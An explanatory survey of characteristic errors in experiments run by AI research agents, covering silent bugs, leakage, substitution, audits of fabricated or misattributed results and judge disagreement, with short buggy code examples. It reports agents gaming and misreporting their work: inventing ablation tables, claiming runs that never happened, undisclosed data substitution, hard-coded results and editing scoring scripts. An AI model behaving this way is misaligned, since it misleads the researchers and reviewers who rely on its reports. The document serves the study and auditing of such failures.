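# Characteristic errors in experiments run by AI research agents

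## How a research agent runs an experiment and where errors enter

A research agent is a language model that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments through tools, with little or no human help. The software around the model, which developers call the harness or scaffold, supplies a memory and the tools (a terminal, a code editor, often web search). It also runs a loop in which the model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Most of these systems do research on machine learning itself, where the whole experiment is a program and needs no laboratory. The agent usually produces a paper and a folder of artefacts, which are the code, settings, logs and result files from its experiments. Readers need these artefacts to check the numbers in the paper.

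### Fixed pipelines and general coding agents

The earliest of these systems follow a sequence of steps that their developers fixed in advance. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a pipeline that starts from a template, a small working experiment written by a person. The model proposes an idea and edits the template's code to test it. If the program crashes, the harness returns the error message and the model tries to repair the code, up to four times. After each experiment, the model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next one, for at most five rounds. It then writes a paper section by section from the notes and plots. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, and had to supply a research direction, two starting ideas, and experiment and plotting code in a prescribed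 format. The template alone took them about 15 hours.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) dropped the template and replaced the single line of experiments with a tree. The model writes several versions of an experiment, the harness runs them in parallel, and a language model picks the versions worth refining. The search starts with a working prototype, then tunes settings, runs the main experiments, and finally runs ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), presented as an assistant for human researchers, takes a person's idea through literature review, planning, data preparation, experiments, interpretation and report writing. The person can check the work after each phase or let the system run without intervention.

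A general coding agent has no such sequence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and access to the open web. The agent chose what to run, handed parts of the work to subagents (further instances of the model with their own instructions) and kept a research log. The team did this for two papers and repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. The Opus agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results, mainly because the agents chose data and experiments poorly and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support.

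The difference matters for tracing errors. A pipeline's developers choose its checks, so any gap in them recurs in every experiment. A general agent largely chooses its own checks, and it may skip a step it was told to take. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five hours.

### One experiment, stage by stage

Suppose a person asks an agent whether a new learning-rate schedule improves a small image classifier. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, and a schedule changes that rate during training. The classifier with its old schedule is the baseline for comparison. A run is one execution of the experiment with fixed code, settings and seed, and the seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Across seeds, the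 baseline's accuracy averages 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of baseline runs land between 89.5% and 90.5%, and about one in twenty falls below 89.0% or above 91.0%, even though only the seed differs.

The agent first reads the task and plans which images to use, how many runs to do and how to measure success. An error can enter before any code exists, because the agent may plan to answer an easier question than the one the person asked. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that the systems they tested sometimes replaced the user's specified measure with another. This is a form of substitution, in which the agent replaces the specified data, component or experiment with an easier one.

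*Writing the code.* The agent programs the new schedule and connects it to the training script. If a bug crashes the program, the harness reports the crash and the agent can fix the bug. A silent bug is harder to notice because the program finishes and returns a plausible but wrong result. For example, the script might build the new schedule but never pass it to the part of the program that updates the weights. Every run meant to test the new schedule would then use the baseline schedule instead, accuracy would be near 90%, and the result would look like a sensible finding of no effect.

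The pipelines' checks catch crashes much more reliably than they catch an error like the unused schedule. Yamada and colleagues' system counts a version of an experiment as "non-buggy" once it executes and a model that can read images flags no problems in its plots. Agent Laboratory adds a judge, a language model that scores from 0 to 1 how closely the code and its output follow the plan. A judge could spot the error, but only if it reads the code closely enough to see that the schedule is never used.

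*Preparing the data.* The agent divides the images into three sets. It trains the classifier on the training set, uses the validation set to choose among models (for instance, among several versions of the schedule), and keeps the test set for the final measurement. If the agent tries twenty schedules on the test images and keeps the winner, part of the winning score is luck with those particular images. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the evaluation data reaches training or model choice and the score overstates performance on new data. Leakage also occurs when the same examples appear in both the training and test sets. Yamada and colleagues found an overlap of about 57% between the two sets when they read the code behind a paper that their system had produced and that had passed peer review at a workshop.

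*Running.* Each run takes time and money, so an agent on a budget tends to use fewer seeds, fewer images and shorter training. If it runs only one seed per schedule, the cheapest design, it can't distinguish a real gain of half a point from the baseline's normal variation between seeds. The harness sets some of these choices in advance. Yamada and colleagues built in repeat runs with different seeds to give a mean and a standard deviation. The language-modelling template of Lu and colleagues ran three seeds on one dataset and one seed on each of the other two.

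*Comparing with the baseline.* A fair comparison gives the old schedule the same data, length of training and tuning effort as the new one. Beel and colleagues describe an agent that tested a variant of cross-validation, which splits data into several parts and holds out each part in turn. The agent planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its code used 2 every time. It also failed to rerun the standard method. The variant came out ahead, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because by design it can save computation but cannot perform better than the standard method. Lu and colleagues report that their system sometimes changed the measure of success and then compared the new value with a baseline measured the old way.

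*Choosing what to report.* By this point the folder may hold dozens of runs. Leaving some out, such as those that crashed, is normal. It becomes selective reporting when the agent omits runs because of their results. Agents can also err by reporting too much. Lu and colleagues examined one paper that included results for every experiment the system had run, some still under log labels such as "Run 2".

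*Writing up.* The model composes the text from notes, logs and whatever remains in its memory of the work. In that same paper, the system named the wrong type of graphics processor, having had no access to that information. When the invented detail is a result, meaning a number or data that no experiment or source produced, the error is called fabrication. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates this from misattribution, in which the number is real but the report assigns it to the wrong experiment, metric or run. An auditor can find a misattributed number in the logs and assign it correctly, but a fabricated number can't be corrected this way.

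### Two questions that sort the errors

Two questions help sort these errors: whether the number a run produces measures what the agent thinks it measures (the measurement question), and whether the report describes what the agent ran (the reporting question).

A paper can report an experiment accurately even if the experiment is flawed, or misreport one that was run correctly. Suppose the agent accidentally copies some test images into the training set, runs both schedules with five seeds each, and reports exactly what it did and found. The report is faithful, but the accuracy is partly measured on images the model was trained on. If instead the data are clean and the code is correct, but the agent ran three seeds and wrote "five", the average is sound but the report misstates how many runs produced it.

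Checking a paper's report of an experiment means comparing its numbers with the result files and logs, and its description of the method with the code and settings. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) treats these as separate checks. A paper that Lu and colleagues examined in detail shows why both are needed. The system had built a generative model with two branches, one of which was supposed to receive an enlarged version of the input. Lu and colleagues confirmed that the main numbers matched the logs exactly, including a 12.8% drop in the error measure on one dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862. But the enlarging layer produced four values and the code passed on only the first two, so the branch received an input no larger than the original. Checking only the numbers would have missed that the paper credited the improvement to a mechanism the code did not contain.

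The table places each error type, using the learning-rate experiment.

| Error | Example | Measurement question | Reporting question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent bug | The script never applies the new schedule | Fails | Fails if the text describes the intended code |
| Substitution | The agent trains on a tenth of the images | Fails if the agent treats the result as that of the full experiment | Fails if the report does not mention it |
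| Data leakage | Test images sit in the training set | Fails | Can pass |
| Noise read as improvement | One run at 90.6% counts as a gain over 90.0% | Fails: the gap may be chance | Passes if the report gives the number of seeds |
| Weak baseline | The agent tunes only the new schedule | Fails: the gap includes the tuning | Passes if the report gives the settings |
| Specification gaming | The agent edits the scoring script to skip difficult images | Fails | Can pass |
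| Selective reporting | The agent runs ten seeds and reports the best | Fails: the best run overstates a typical one | Fails |
| Misattribution | Validation accuracy appears as test accuracy | Can pass | Fails |
| Fabrication | The report gives an accuracy for a run that never took place | Has no number to examine | Fails |

Some of these placements are debatable. A silent bug nearly always makes the text differ from the code, because the agent describes the program it believes it wrote. Whether a substitution is an error depends almost entirely on disclosure, so running a small experiment is not an error if the agent reports it as small.

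### Error and intent

Neither question covers why the agent went wrong. Suppose the report on the learning-rate experiment gives 90.8% as the mean of five seeds, but the folder contains only one result file. The script may have looped over five seeds and overwritten the same file each time, so the "mean" covers only the last run. The agent may have run out of time after one run and left the wording of its plan in the text. Or it may have written "five" because a reviewer would distrust "one". Reading the code might reveal the overwriting loop, but it would not distinguish between the other two explanations, since both leave one file and the same false sentence.

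An agent may invent even a whole table of results without intending to deceive. An early version of *The AI Scientist*'s writing instructions told the model always to include ablation studies. When limited computing had kept the system from running any, it sometimes made up a whole table of them. Lu and colleagues report that they solved the problem by telling the model to include only results it had directly observed. Their account fits a model filling in a required section at least as well as one trying to mislead.

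Logs help explain an agent's behavior, but only up to a point. Luo and colleagues found one run of Agent Laboratory that used only a subset of the supplied data and another that created a synthetic dataset, and neither paper disclosed this. Only the logs recorded the reason, faster training or prototyping, which points to a shortcut. But the model generated that reason too, and *Beyond fabrication* cites earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. Researchers with full logs can also disagree about how to classify what an agent did. Some collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking (a common name for specification gaming), but Kirgis and colleagues reserved the term for work that deceives the verifier into giving a high score to an unsupported result.

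Controlled experiments can reveal somewhat more than reading logs, because they change what the agent stands to gain. Luo and colleagues gave two systems a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system trying to look good would report only the higher one. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system did this. The choice of measure varied with the order in which the task description listed the two, which looks more like carelessness than strategy. However, the experiment covered only two systems and one artificial task.

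## How audits find and count these errors

An auditor can check a research agent's paper by reading the paper, the code or the logs, or by running the code again. Each method reveals different errors. In the learning-rate experiment, an auditor who reads only the paper may notice that the abstract and the table give different accuracies, or that a value is impossible. For example, the accuracy of a single run on 1,000 test images must be a multiple of 0.1 points, so 90.55% can't be right. But the auditor can't learn from the paper that the script never applied the new schedule.

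An auditor can check whether the program uses the schedule by following it through the code from the line that builds it to the line that should use it. The code also shows which images went into which set, and whether a "result" is just a number the agent typed in. The auditor needs the logs to find out how many times the agent ran the program, in which version, and which outputs it threw away. If the logs record ten runs and the paper reports three, the auditor can look at the other seven and ask why the agent left them out.

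Logs can also be incomplete or misleading. An agent can overwrite or delete them, and a line such as "new schedule, seed 3" may only repeat a label from the faulty script. Rerunning the code settles some of these doubts, but it can take as much computing time as the original experiment.

### How much the code and logs help

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to logs and code helps an auditor. They used projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 to assemble 200 test cases for each of four faults: badly chosen benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics, and picking results after seeing the test scores. Half of the cases contained the fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, judged the cases from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together. Its accuracy rose from 51.4%, about what guessing would achieve, to 74.0% with the logs and code.

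The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Some of this gain comes from how the team built the test. Leakage was rare or absent in the real projects, so they inserted it by hand, adding the test set to the training set in the code and editing the logs to match, which left little to notice in the paper. This fault is also cruder than many real leaks, so an auditor may do worse than 80% in practice. With only the paper, the judge caught 32% of the cases where results were picked after seeing the test scores. It caught 67% with the logs and code, which let it compare the reported runs with all the others.

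False alarms are a bigger problem than the 74% suggests. Even with all the material, the judge flagged 30.0% of the sound projects, against 78.3% of the faulty ones. At these rates, if only 100 projects in 1,000 had a given fault, the judge would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. A judge like this can help decide which projects a person should read first, but its verdicts aren't reliable enough to use on their own.

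More recent models do much better on a related task. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every step, along with "audit agents", language models that search these records to answer questions about the work. In one test, the team altered 25 of 50 claims from the system's report to inflate the results. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of altered claims it flagged. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one that flags every claim scores 0.67. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the research records and 0.268 with the report alone.

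Scores also depended on how the records were organised. The same model scored lower on the records of two other research systems, even though it had full access to them. In one case, the report had been altered to remove a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

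Queen and colleagues then ran a small study in which eight human reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the team had inserted into a paper written from the system's work. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question. Reviewers with an audit agent reported 33 findings, 14 of which matched an inserted error. Those without one reported 21, of which 1 matched. On average, each reviewer found 3.5 distinct inserted errors with an audit agent and 0.25 without.

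The developers tested their own tool on one paper, and the two groups differed in their access to records as well as in whether they had an audit agent. Some of the unmatched findings may also have been real errors that nobody planted. Still, four people with the code found almost none of the planted errors in an hour, so publishing code with a paper does not guarantee that a reviewer will be able to use it.

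### Counting errors claim by claim

To say how common errors are, an audit needs something to count, and one choice is the single reported result. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, give a coding agent a paper and its code and take it through four stages:

1. **Extraction.** The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each one as a claim.
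2. **Static analysis.** It reads the code and any stored logs without running anything, and settles the claims that these clearly confirm or contradict.
3. **Execution.** It runs the relevant experiments for the claims that are still open.
4. **Verdict.** It places each claim in one of six categories.

Each claim gets one of six labels. One is "verified", and two are for claims that the agent can't settle, because it found either no relevant code or too little evidence. The other three are kinds of "fabrication". In data fabrication, the code uses data other than what the paper describes. In experiment fabrication, the code follows a different procedure. In result fabrication, the reported number differs from what the code produces or the logs record. A claim that fits more than one kind of fabrication gets the first label that applies, in the order given here.

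"Fabrication" here covers any mismatch between the paper and the code, including a wrongly coded formula, an undisclosed switch to synthetic data, or a real number copied from the wrong row. Because an ordinary bug can cause such a mismatch, the rates below do not show how often agents made numbers up.

Chen and colleagues applied the tool to 144 papers containing 6,978 claims. The research systems AI Scientist (the template-based 2024 version), MLR-Agent (2025) and FARS (2026) wrote 30 papers each. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as main author, to which people could also contribute.

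| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Could not be settled | Labelled fabricated | Papers with at least one fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
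| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

The overall figure of 21.2% depends heavily on the mix of papers. The rejected conference papers supplied a fifth of the claims but about half of the fabrication labels, while FARS supplied almost none of those labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS's newer models and more elaborate design may explain this, but the sources differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the cause.

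The tool labelled 11.7% of the claims in the accepted conference papers as fabricated, against 53.6% in the rejected ones, but it could not settle 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it did settle, it labelled about 37% as fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones, which is a much smaller gap.

Six researchers checked the 144 claims that the tool had flagged in 30 of the papers, with two researchers per claim. They confirmed 142, which gives the tool a precision of 98.6%. They did not search the papers for fabrications that the tool had missed, so its recall, the share of all fabrications that it catches, is unknown.

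Recall in the same study may be low. Those results came from Claude Code, which Chen and colleagues chose for the full audit. When they ran another coding agent, Codex, on the same 30 papers, it flagged 337 claims, and they confirmed 270 as fabrications. Precision was lower, at 80.1%, but the number of confirmed fabrications nearly doubled. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications that Codex found, so the true rate, on this broad definition, is probably well above 21.2%.

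Agents4Science also used AI reviewers, so Chen and colleagues could check whether those reviewers had raised the same problems. In the 38 conference papers with fabrications, the reviewers questioned only 13.8% of the 1,027 claims that the tool flagged. They did best on mismatched data (51.9%) and worst on mismatched experiments (10.2%), which made up most of the flagged claims. When they caught a problem, they usually noticed a contradiction within the paper, and in only 4.1% of cases a mismatch between text and code. This fits the near-chance result that Luo and colleagues got from papers alone. The comparison doesn't show how much the tool missed, because nobody counted the valid problems that only the reviewers found.

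### Grading whole submissions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grades whole submissions against conditions that scientists set in advance, because checking individual numbers does not establish whether an agent did the research it was asked to do. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also described what a successful follow-up would have to establish. A language model turned these descriptions into task instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 corrections.

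Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, giving 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents had no time limit, and the harness restarted an agent up to five times if it judged its work unfinished. The instructions listed every condition the graders would apply, including the rule that numbers in the paper must trace to the logs, so any agent that broke a rule had already read it.

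The judge, GPT-6 Astra, assessed each submission's integrity, its completeness, and whether it met the scientist's standard. It graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed that it was met. To pass the integrity check, a submission had to satisfy every integrity criterion. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, and none passed all three checks. The table sorts the integrity failures by category, and a submission can appear in more than one.

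| Integrity failure | All agents (135 submissions) | GPT-6 Astra (15) | GPT-5.6 Sol (15) | Claude Opus 5.5 (15) | Other six agents (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between paper and code | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 77 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 61 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
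| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed the integrity check | 114 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 90 |

All 15 submissions from each of the six agents in the last column failed. These agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so even an agent close to the frontier in mid-2026 could fail every time. At least two of GPT-6 Astra's four failing submissions fall into none of the seven categories.

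Required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. The required records included a dated plan written before the evaluation runs and a training log for each seed. Without such records, an auditor can't tell whether an agent changed its plan after seeing the results, or whether a seed ever ran.

### Which criteria fail

A submission fails the integrity check if it breaks even one criterion, so the total of 114 failed submissions gives little idea of what went wrong. *Beyond fabrication* counts the judge's published verdicts by criterion. The 135 submissions received 2,376 integrity verdicts, about 18 each, and 469 of those verdicts (20%) were failures.

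| What the criterion checks | Share of verdicts that were failures |
|---|---|
| The code matches the method in the paper | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The paper reports baselines honestly | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
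| Results are not hard-coded | 1% |
| The agent did not pass off external code | 1% |

Most failures, then, are mismatches between the write-up and the work. According to the judge's explanations, one paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, another reported ten seeds when nine had run, and a third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. The missing term could overturn a conclusion, while the missing seed probably changes very little, but each mismatch counts as a failure.

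The low rates at the bottom of the table are not equally reliable. The judge can read hard-coded results in the code, so the 1% rate is fairly good evidence that hard-coding was rare. Selective reporting is harder to detect, because a judge can only notice a missing run if it left a trace. The 5% rate may be low partly because the agents failed to save some runs.

Failure rates also vary widely between agents. The share of verdicts that failed the criterion on code matching the paper was zero for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 56% and 84% for each of the other six. Submissions that failed the integrity check took a median of 9.2 hours to produce, against 2.3 hours for those that passed. The weaker agents ran longer, and the link between time and failure disappears once the analysis accounts for which agent did the work and on which problem.

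### Disagreement between judges

All of these verdicts come from GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents and ranked first. Lee and colleagues tested the judge against the scientists, who read three anonymous submissions for each of their own papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of their assessments of whether a submission had met its goal, and with 83% of the weaknesses they listed that the criteria covered. However, the scientists assessed papers, and many integrity failures only show up in code and logs. Their agreement therefore supports the verdicts on scientific success much more strongly than those on integrity.

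*Beyond fabrication* tests the integrity verdicts more directly by grading 30 of the submissions again with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, using the same instructions and criteria. The second judge passed 12 of the 30, the first passed 6, and they agreed on 22. Both ranked the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight developers in the same order, which is weak evidence against favouritism, though 30 submissions are too few to rule it out. The judges also had different harnesses and file access, so the difference in passes may not come from the models alone.

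*Beyond fabrication* concludes that the disagreement between the two judges is not just noise, because each judge was highly consistent when it graded a submission more than once. However, the second judge graded only four submissions more than once and the other 26 only once. Lee and colleagues ran a larger test, in which each of the two models graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 69.2%. Some of the disagreement may therefore be due to chance, but chance alone would not obviously make one judge so much more lenient than the other.

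Claude Opus 5.5 was nevertheless the more consistent of the two judges on individual integrity criteria, at 92.7% against 87.6%. A judge can be more consistent on criteria but less consistent on verdicts because a submission fails if it fails any one criterion. Inconsistency on a single criterion therefore changes the verdict only when the submission passes all the others, so the choice of judge matters most for borderline submissions. The finding that integrity failures are common seems reliable because both judges failed most of the sample, but the exact count of 114 seems less reliable.

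### Claims, criteria and papers

The audits report three main rates: 21% of claims, 20% of criteria and 84% of submissions. The first two are close by coincidence, so their similarity is not evidence for either.

Suppose the learning-rate paper reports 40 numbers, 20 of them for the new schedule, and the script never applied that schedule. Counting by claim could give 20 fabricated numbers out of 40, or 50%. Checking the paper against 18 criteria might give one failure, or about 6%, because the code does not match the paper. Counting by paper gives one bad paper out of one. Suppose instead that the code is correct and the agent miscopied a single number. The rate by claim drops to 2.5%. The rate by criterion is again about 6% if one of the criteria covers that number, and zero if none does. The paper still counts as bad if the audit finds the error.

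Changing the unit can even reverse a ranking. In the figures from Chen and colleagues, MLR-Agent's fabrication rate is over four times that of the accepted conference papers when we count claims (50.9% against 11.7%), but slightly lower when we count papers with at least one fabrication (50.0% against 59.3%). Its fabrications are concentrated in half of its papers, and those papers are short, with about 18 claims each. The accepted papers average about 90 claims, so each has many more chances to contain a fabricated one. Counting by paper therefore tends to make long papers look worse.

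Strict pass rules have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of its integrity criteria, but 4 of its 15 submissions still failed. If a submission needs only 90% of the criteria to pass, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's submissions that pass rises from 27% to 60%. None of the other six agents' submissions pass under either rule.

The audits also treat missing evidence differently. Chen and colleagues put claims they can't settle in a separate category, which the 21.2% excludes. In *Into the Unknown*, a claim that the judge can't verify may fail the integrity check. An agent that loses its logs would therefore look better in the first audit and worse in the second. The audits also differ in coverage. FabScore tries to check every numerical result, whereas the judge in *Into the Unknown* uses only two or three criteria per submission to check whether numbers can be traced, though each paper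 contains well over a hundred numbers.

We also can't infer a trend over time from the two audits. The rate by paper is 48% for the older set and 84% for the newer one, but the newer agents faced open problems in the natural sciences, and a submission failed if it broke a single criterion. Within each audit, the most recent system (FARS in one, GPT-6 Astra in the other) had the lowest failure rate.

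## Silent bugs in experiment code

A silent bug lets an experiment run to the end and return a plausible but wrong result, as when a script builds a new learning-rate schedule and never uses it. Software engineers dealt with such bugs long before research agents existed. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), a study of the shared code that machine-learning experiments rely on, divides bugs into crashes and silent bugs. Silent bugs can cause wrong outputs, wrong gradients (the quantities used to adjust the model's weights during training) or poor performance without raising an error. According to the study, no universal check can catch them all. A check needs a correct answer to compare the output with, and nobody knows that answer yet for a new experiment.

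### Crashes, simplifications and chance

A silent bug lets the program finish and return a number in the expected range, so the agent has no obvious reason to distrust it. A crash wastes time, but it can't alone put a false result in a paper because the program stops before returning a number.

A deliberate simplification also changes the result, but the code does what the agent intended, whereas with a silent bug it doesn't. If the agent trains for 10 passes through the data instead of 100 to save time, the program is correct and the remaining question is whether the report mentions the change. An old schedule in the training loop could be a deliberate simplification, or the agent could have written it as a placeholder, noted in a comment that it would replace it, and then forgotten. An auditor who compared only the paper with the code would see the same mismatch either way and need the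 logs to tell which it was.

Averaging over more seeds reduces chance variation but doesn't remove the error from a silent bug. Every run has the same bug, so a hundred runs give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Six kinds of silent bug

*A setting that the program never reads.* In the learning-rate experiment, the faulty script might look like this:

```python
schedule = build_schedule(config["schedule"])   # "old" or "new"

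for step, batch in enumerate(training_batches):
    rate = old_schedule(step)                   # should be schedule(step)
    update_weights(model, batch, rate)
```

Both arms of the comparison now train with the old schedule and differ only by seed. The "new" schedule will still appear to win half the time, often by a margin that looks meaningful. Each run's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 points. If the differences are normally distributed, the agent would see the "new" schedule win by more than 0.5 points in about 24% of comparisons. With five seeds per arm, this falls to about 6%. The agent would then usually report that the schedule makes no difference, which is also unsupported because the experiment never ran the new schedule.

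Using the same seed in both arms can expose this bug. If training is otherwise deterministic, the two arms return exactly the same accuracy, which would be very unlikely if they had used different schedules.

*A wrong formula for the loss or metric.* The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and the metric is the one the paper reports. This code computes accuracy in batches and averages the results:

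```python
scores = [accuracy(model, batch) for batch in test_batches]
result = sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Averaging the per-batch accuracies is right only if all batches are the same size. Suppose 1,000 test images form three batches of 300 and a last batch of 100, and the classifier scores 90% on the first three and 80% on the last. The code returns 87.5%, but the true accuracy is 89.0%, because each image in the small batch counts three times as much as an image in the others. The ranking of the two arms may still be correct if both use the faulty formula, but probably not if the agent rewrites the metric for only one of them.

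Getting the direction of a metric wrong does more damage. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five research systems had written about optimisation problems in computing. One paper presented a cost, where lower is better, as a score where higher is better, so the baseline's 1,035.1 looked like the best result when it was the worst. Chen and colleagues' broad definition of "fabrication" also includes formulas that were coded incorrectly.

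*A missing term in a model.* A simulation can leave out part of an equation and still produce a smooth, believable curve. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, describe such a case from Idaho National Laboratory. A developer used Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to reproduce a published model of how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, escapes from an irradiated ceramic as it heats up. Radiation damage creates defects that trap tritium. Heating repairs some of these defects, which releases the tritium they held. In simplified form, the agent's first version was:

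```python
change_in_trapped = capture_rate * free - escape_rate * trapped
# missing: - repair_rate * trapped
```

Without the last term, the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly to the repair of defects. Bhave and colleagues report that human review and extensive testing found the omission, which automated checks alone had missed. The source paper was ambiguous about the term and the agent reproduced the gap, so comparing the code with the paper might not have revealed the error. A developer supervised the agent closely in this project, so this single case does not show how often an unsupervised agent would make the same mistake.

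Fitting can hide this kind of mistake. The team later tuned the model's parameters to the experimental data, which reduced its error from 23.1% to 9.2%. Tuning is legitimate when the model is correct, but if the model is incomplete, the parameters can shift to compensate for the missing term, so a good fit is weak evidence that the equation is right.

*An exception handler that returns a default.* An exception handler is code that takes over when an error occurs. Programmers use it to keep one failed run from stopping a long series:

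```python
try:
    loss = evaluate(model, validation_images)
except Exception:
    loss = 0.0
```

Here the handler turns a crash into a silent bug. Lower loss is better, so a failed run gets a perfect score, and a program that picks the best run will pick the failed one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a harness that compares versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to use. Coding agents had written about 70% of the harness's code. Its default scoring let a run that stopped early rank above completed runs on metrics it had never produced.

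Defaults can mislead auditors too. Meng and colleagues reran the code behind papers by AutoResearchClaw, a research system with 23 fixed stages. Five of its 15 programs depended on helper files that were missing when the team ran each program by itself. Without these files, the evaluator returned a fallback score that differed from the score in the paper. Such a mismatch shows that the submitted code is incomplete, but the original score may still be correct.

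*Stale cached results.* To avoid repeating work, a script may save each result and load it the next time:

```python
path = f"results/{dataset}_seed{seed}.json"
if os.path.exists(path):
    return load(path)
result = train_and_test(schedule, dataset, seed)
save(path, result)
return result
```

The cached result's file name records the dataset and the seed but not the schedule. If the agent runs the old schedule first, every later run of the new schedule with the same seed loads the old result. The two arms agree exactly, as they do when the program ignores a setting, but the second arm also finishes within seconds. The problem is harder to spot when the agent fixes an error in the data preparation halfway through the project. The cached baseline results are from before the fix, so comparing them with new results mixes the effect of the schedule with the effect of the fix.

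*Behaviour that depends on an environment variable.* An environment variable is a setting that lives in the computer's session and not in the program's files. Two people can run identical code and get different results because their sessions differ:

```python
if os.environ.get("TUNE") == "1":
    settings = search_for_best_settings()
else:
    settings = DEFAULTS
```

When Meng and colleagues reran solutions by The AI Scientist-v2, seven of the 12 papers they checked reported a score that the rerun did not reproduce. In two of the seven, an environment variable controlled whether the program tuned its settings. The variable had a different value during the rerun, so the program skipped the tuning and used its defaults. The score for one solution, to a problem about placing language models on graphics processors, fell from 26.26 to 22.34 (higher is better). A human expert's solution had scored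 21.89, so almost all of the system's advantage came from tuning that the code did not reliably perform.

Unlike in the other five kinds, the higher score was real in the session where the agent obtained it, but it depended on a condition that the submitted code did not hold constant. AutoResearchClaw had a related problem on another task. Its copy of the evaluator contained a patch that the official one lacked, so the same program received two different scores.

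### Why agents leave silent bugs in place

A crash usually gives an error message with the file, line and type of error, so the agent knows where to start debugging. A silent bug produces no message, so the agent goes on to the next step.

Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that agents depend heavily on the quality of error messages. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 590 errors in 96 attempts by agents to turn visual designs into working code. The agents recovered from more than 85% of errors that gave a structured message like a compiler's, but from 17% of those that gave only an ambiguous sign of a configuration problem. Configuration problems may also be harder to fix, which could explain part of the gap. A silent bug gives an agent even less information than an ambiguous sign does.

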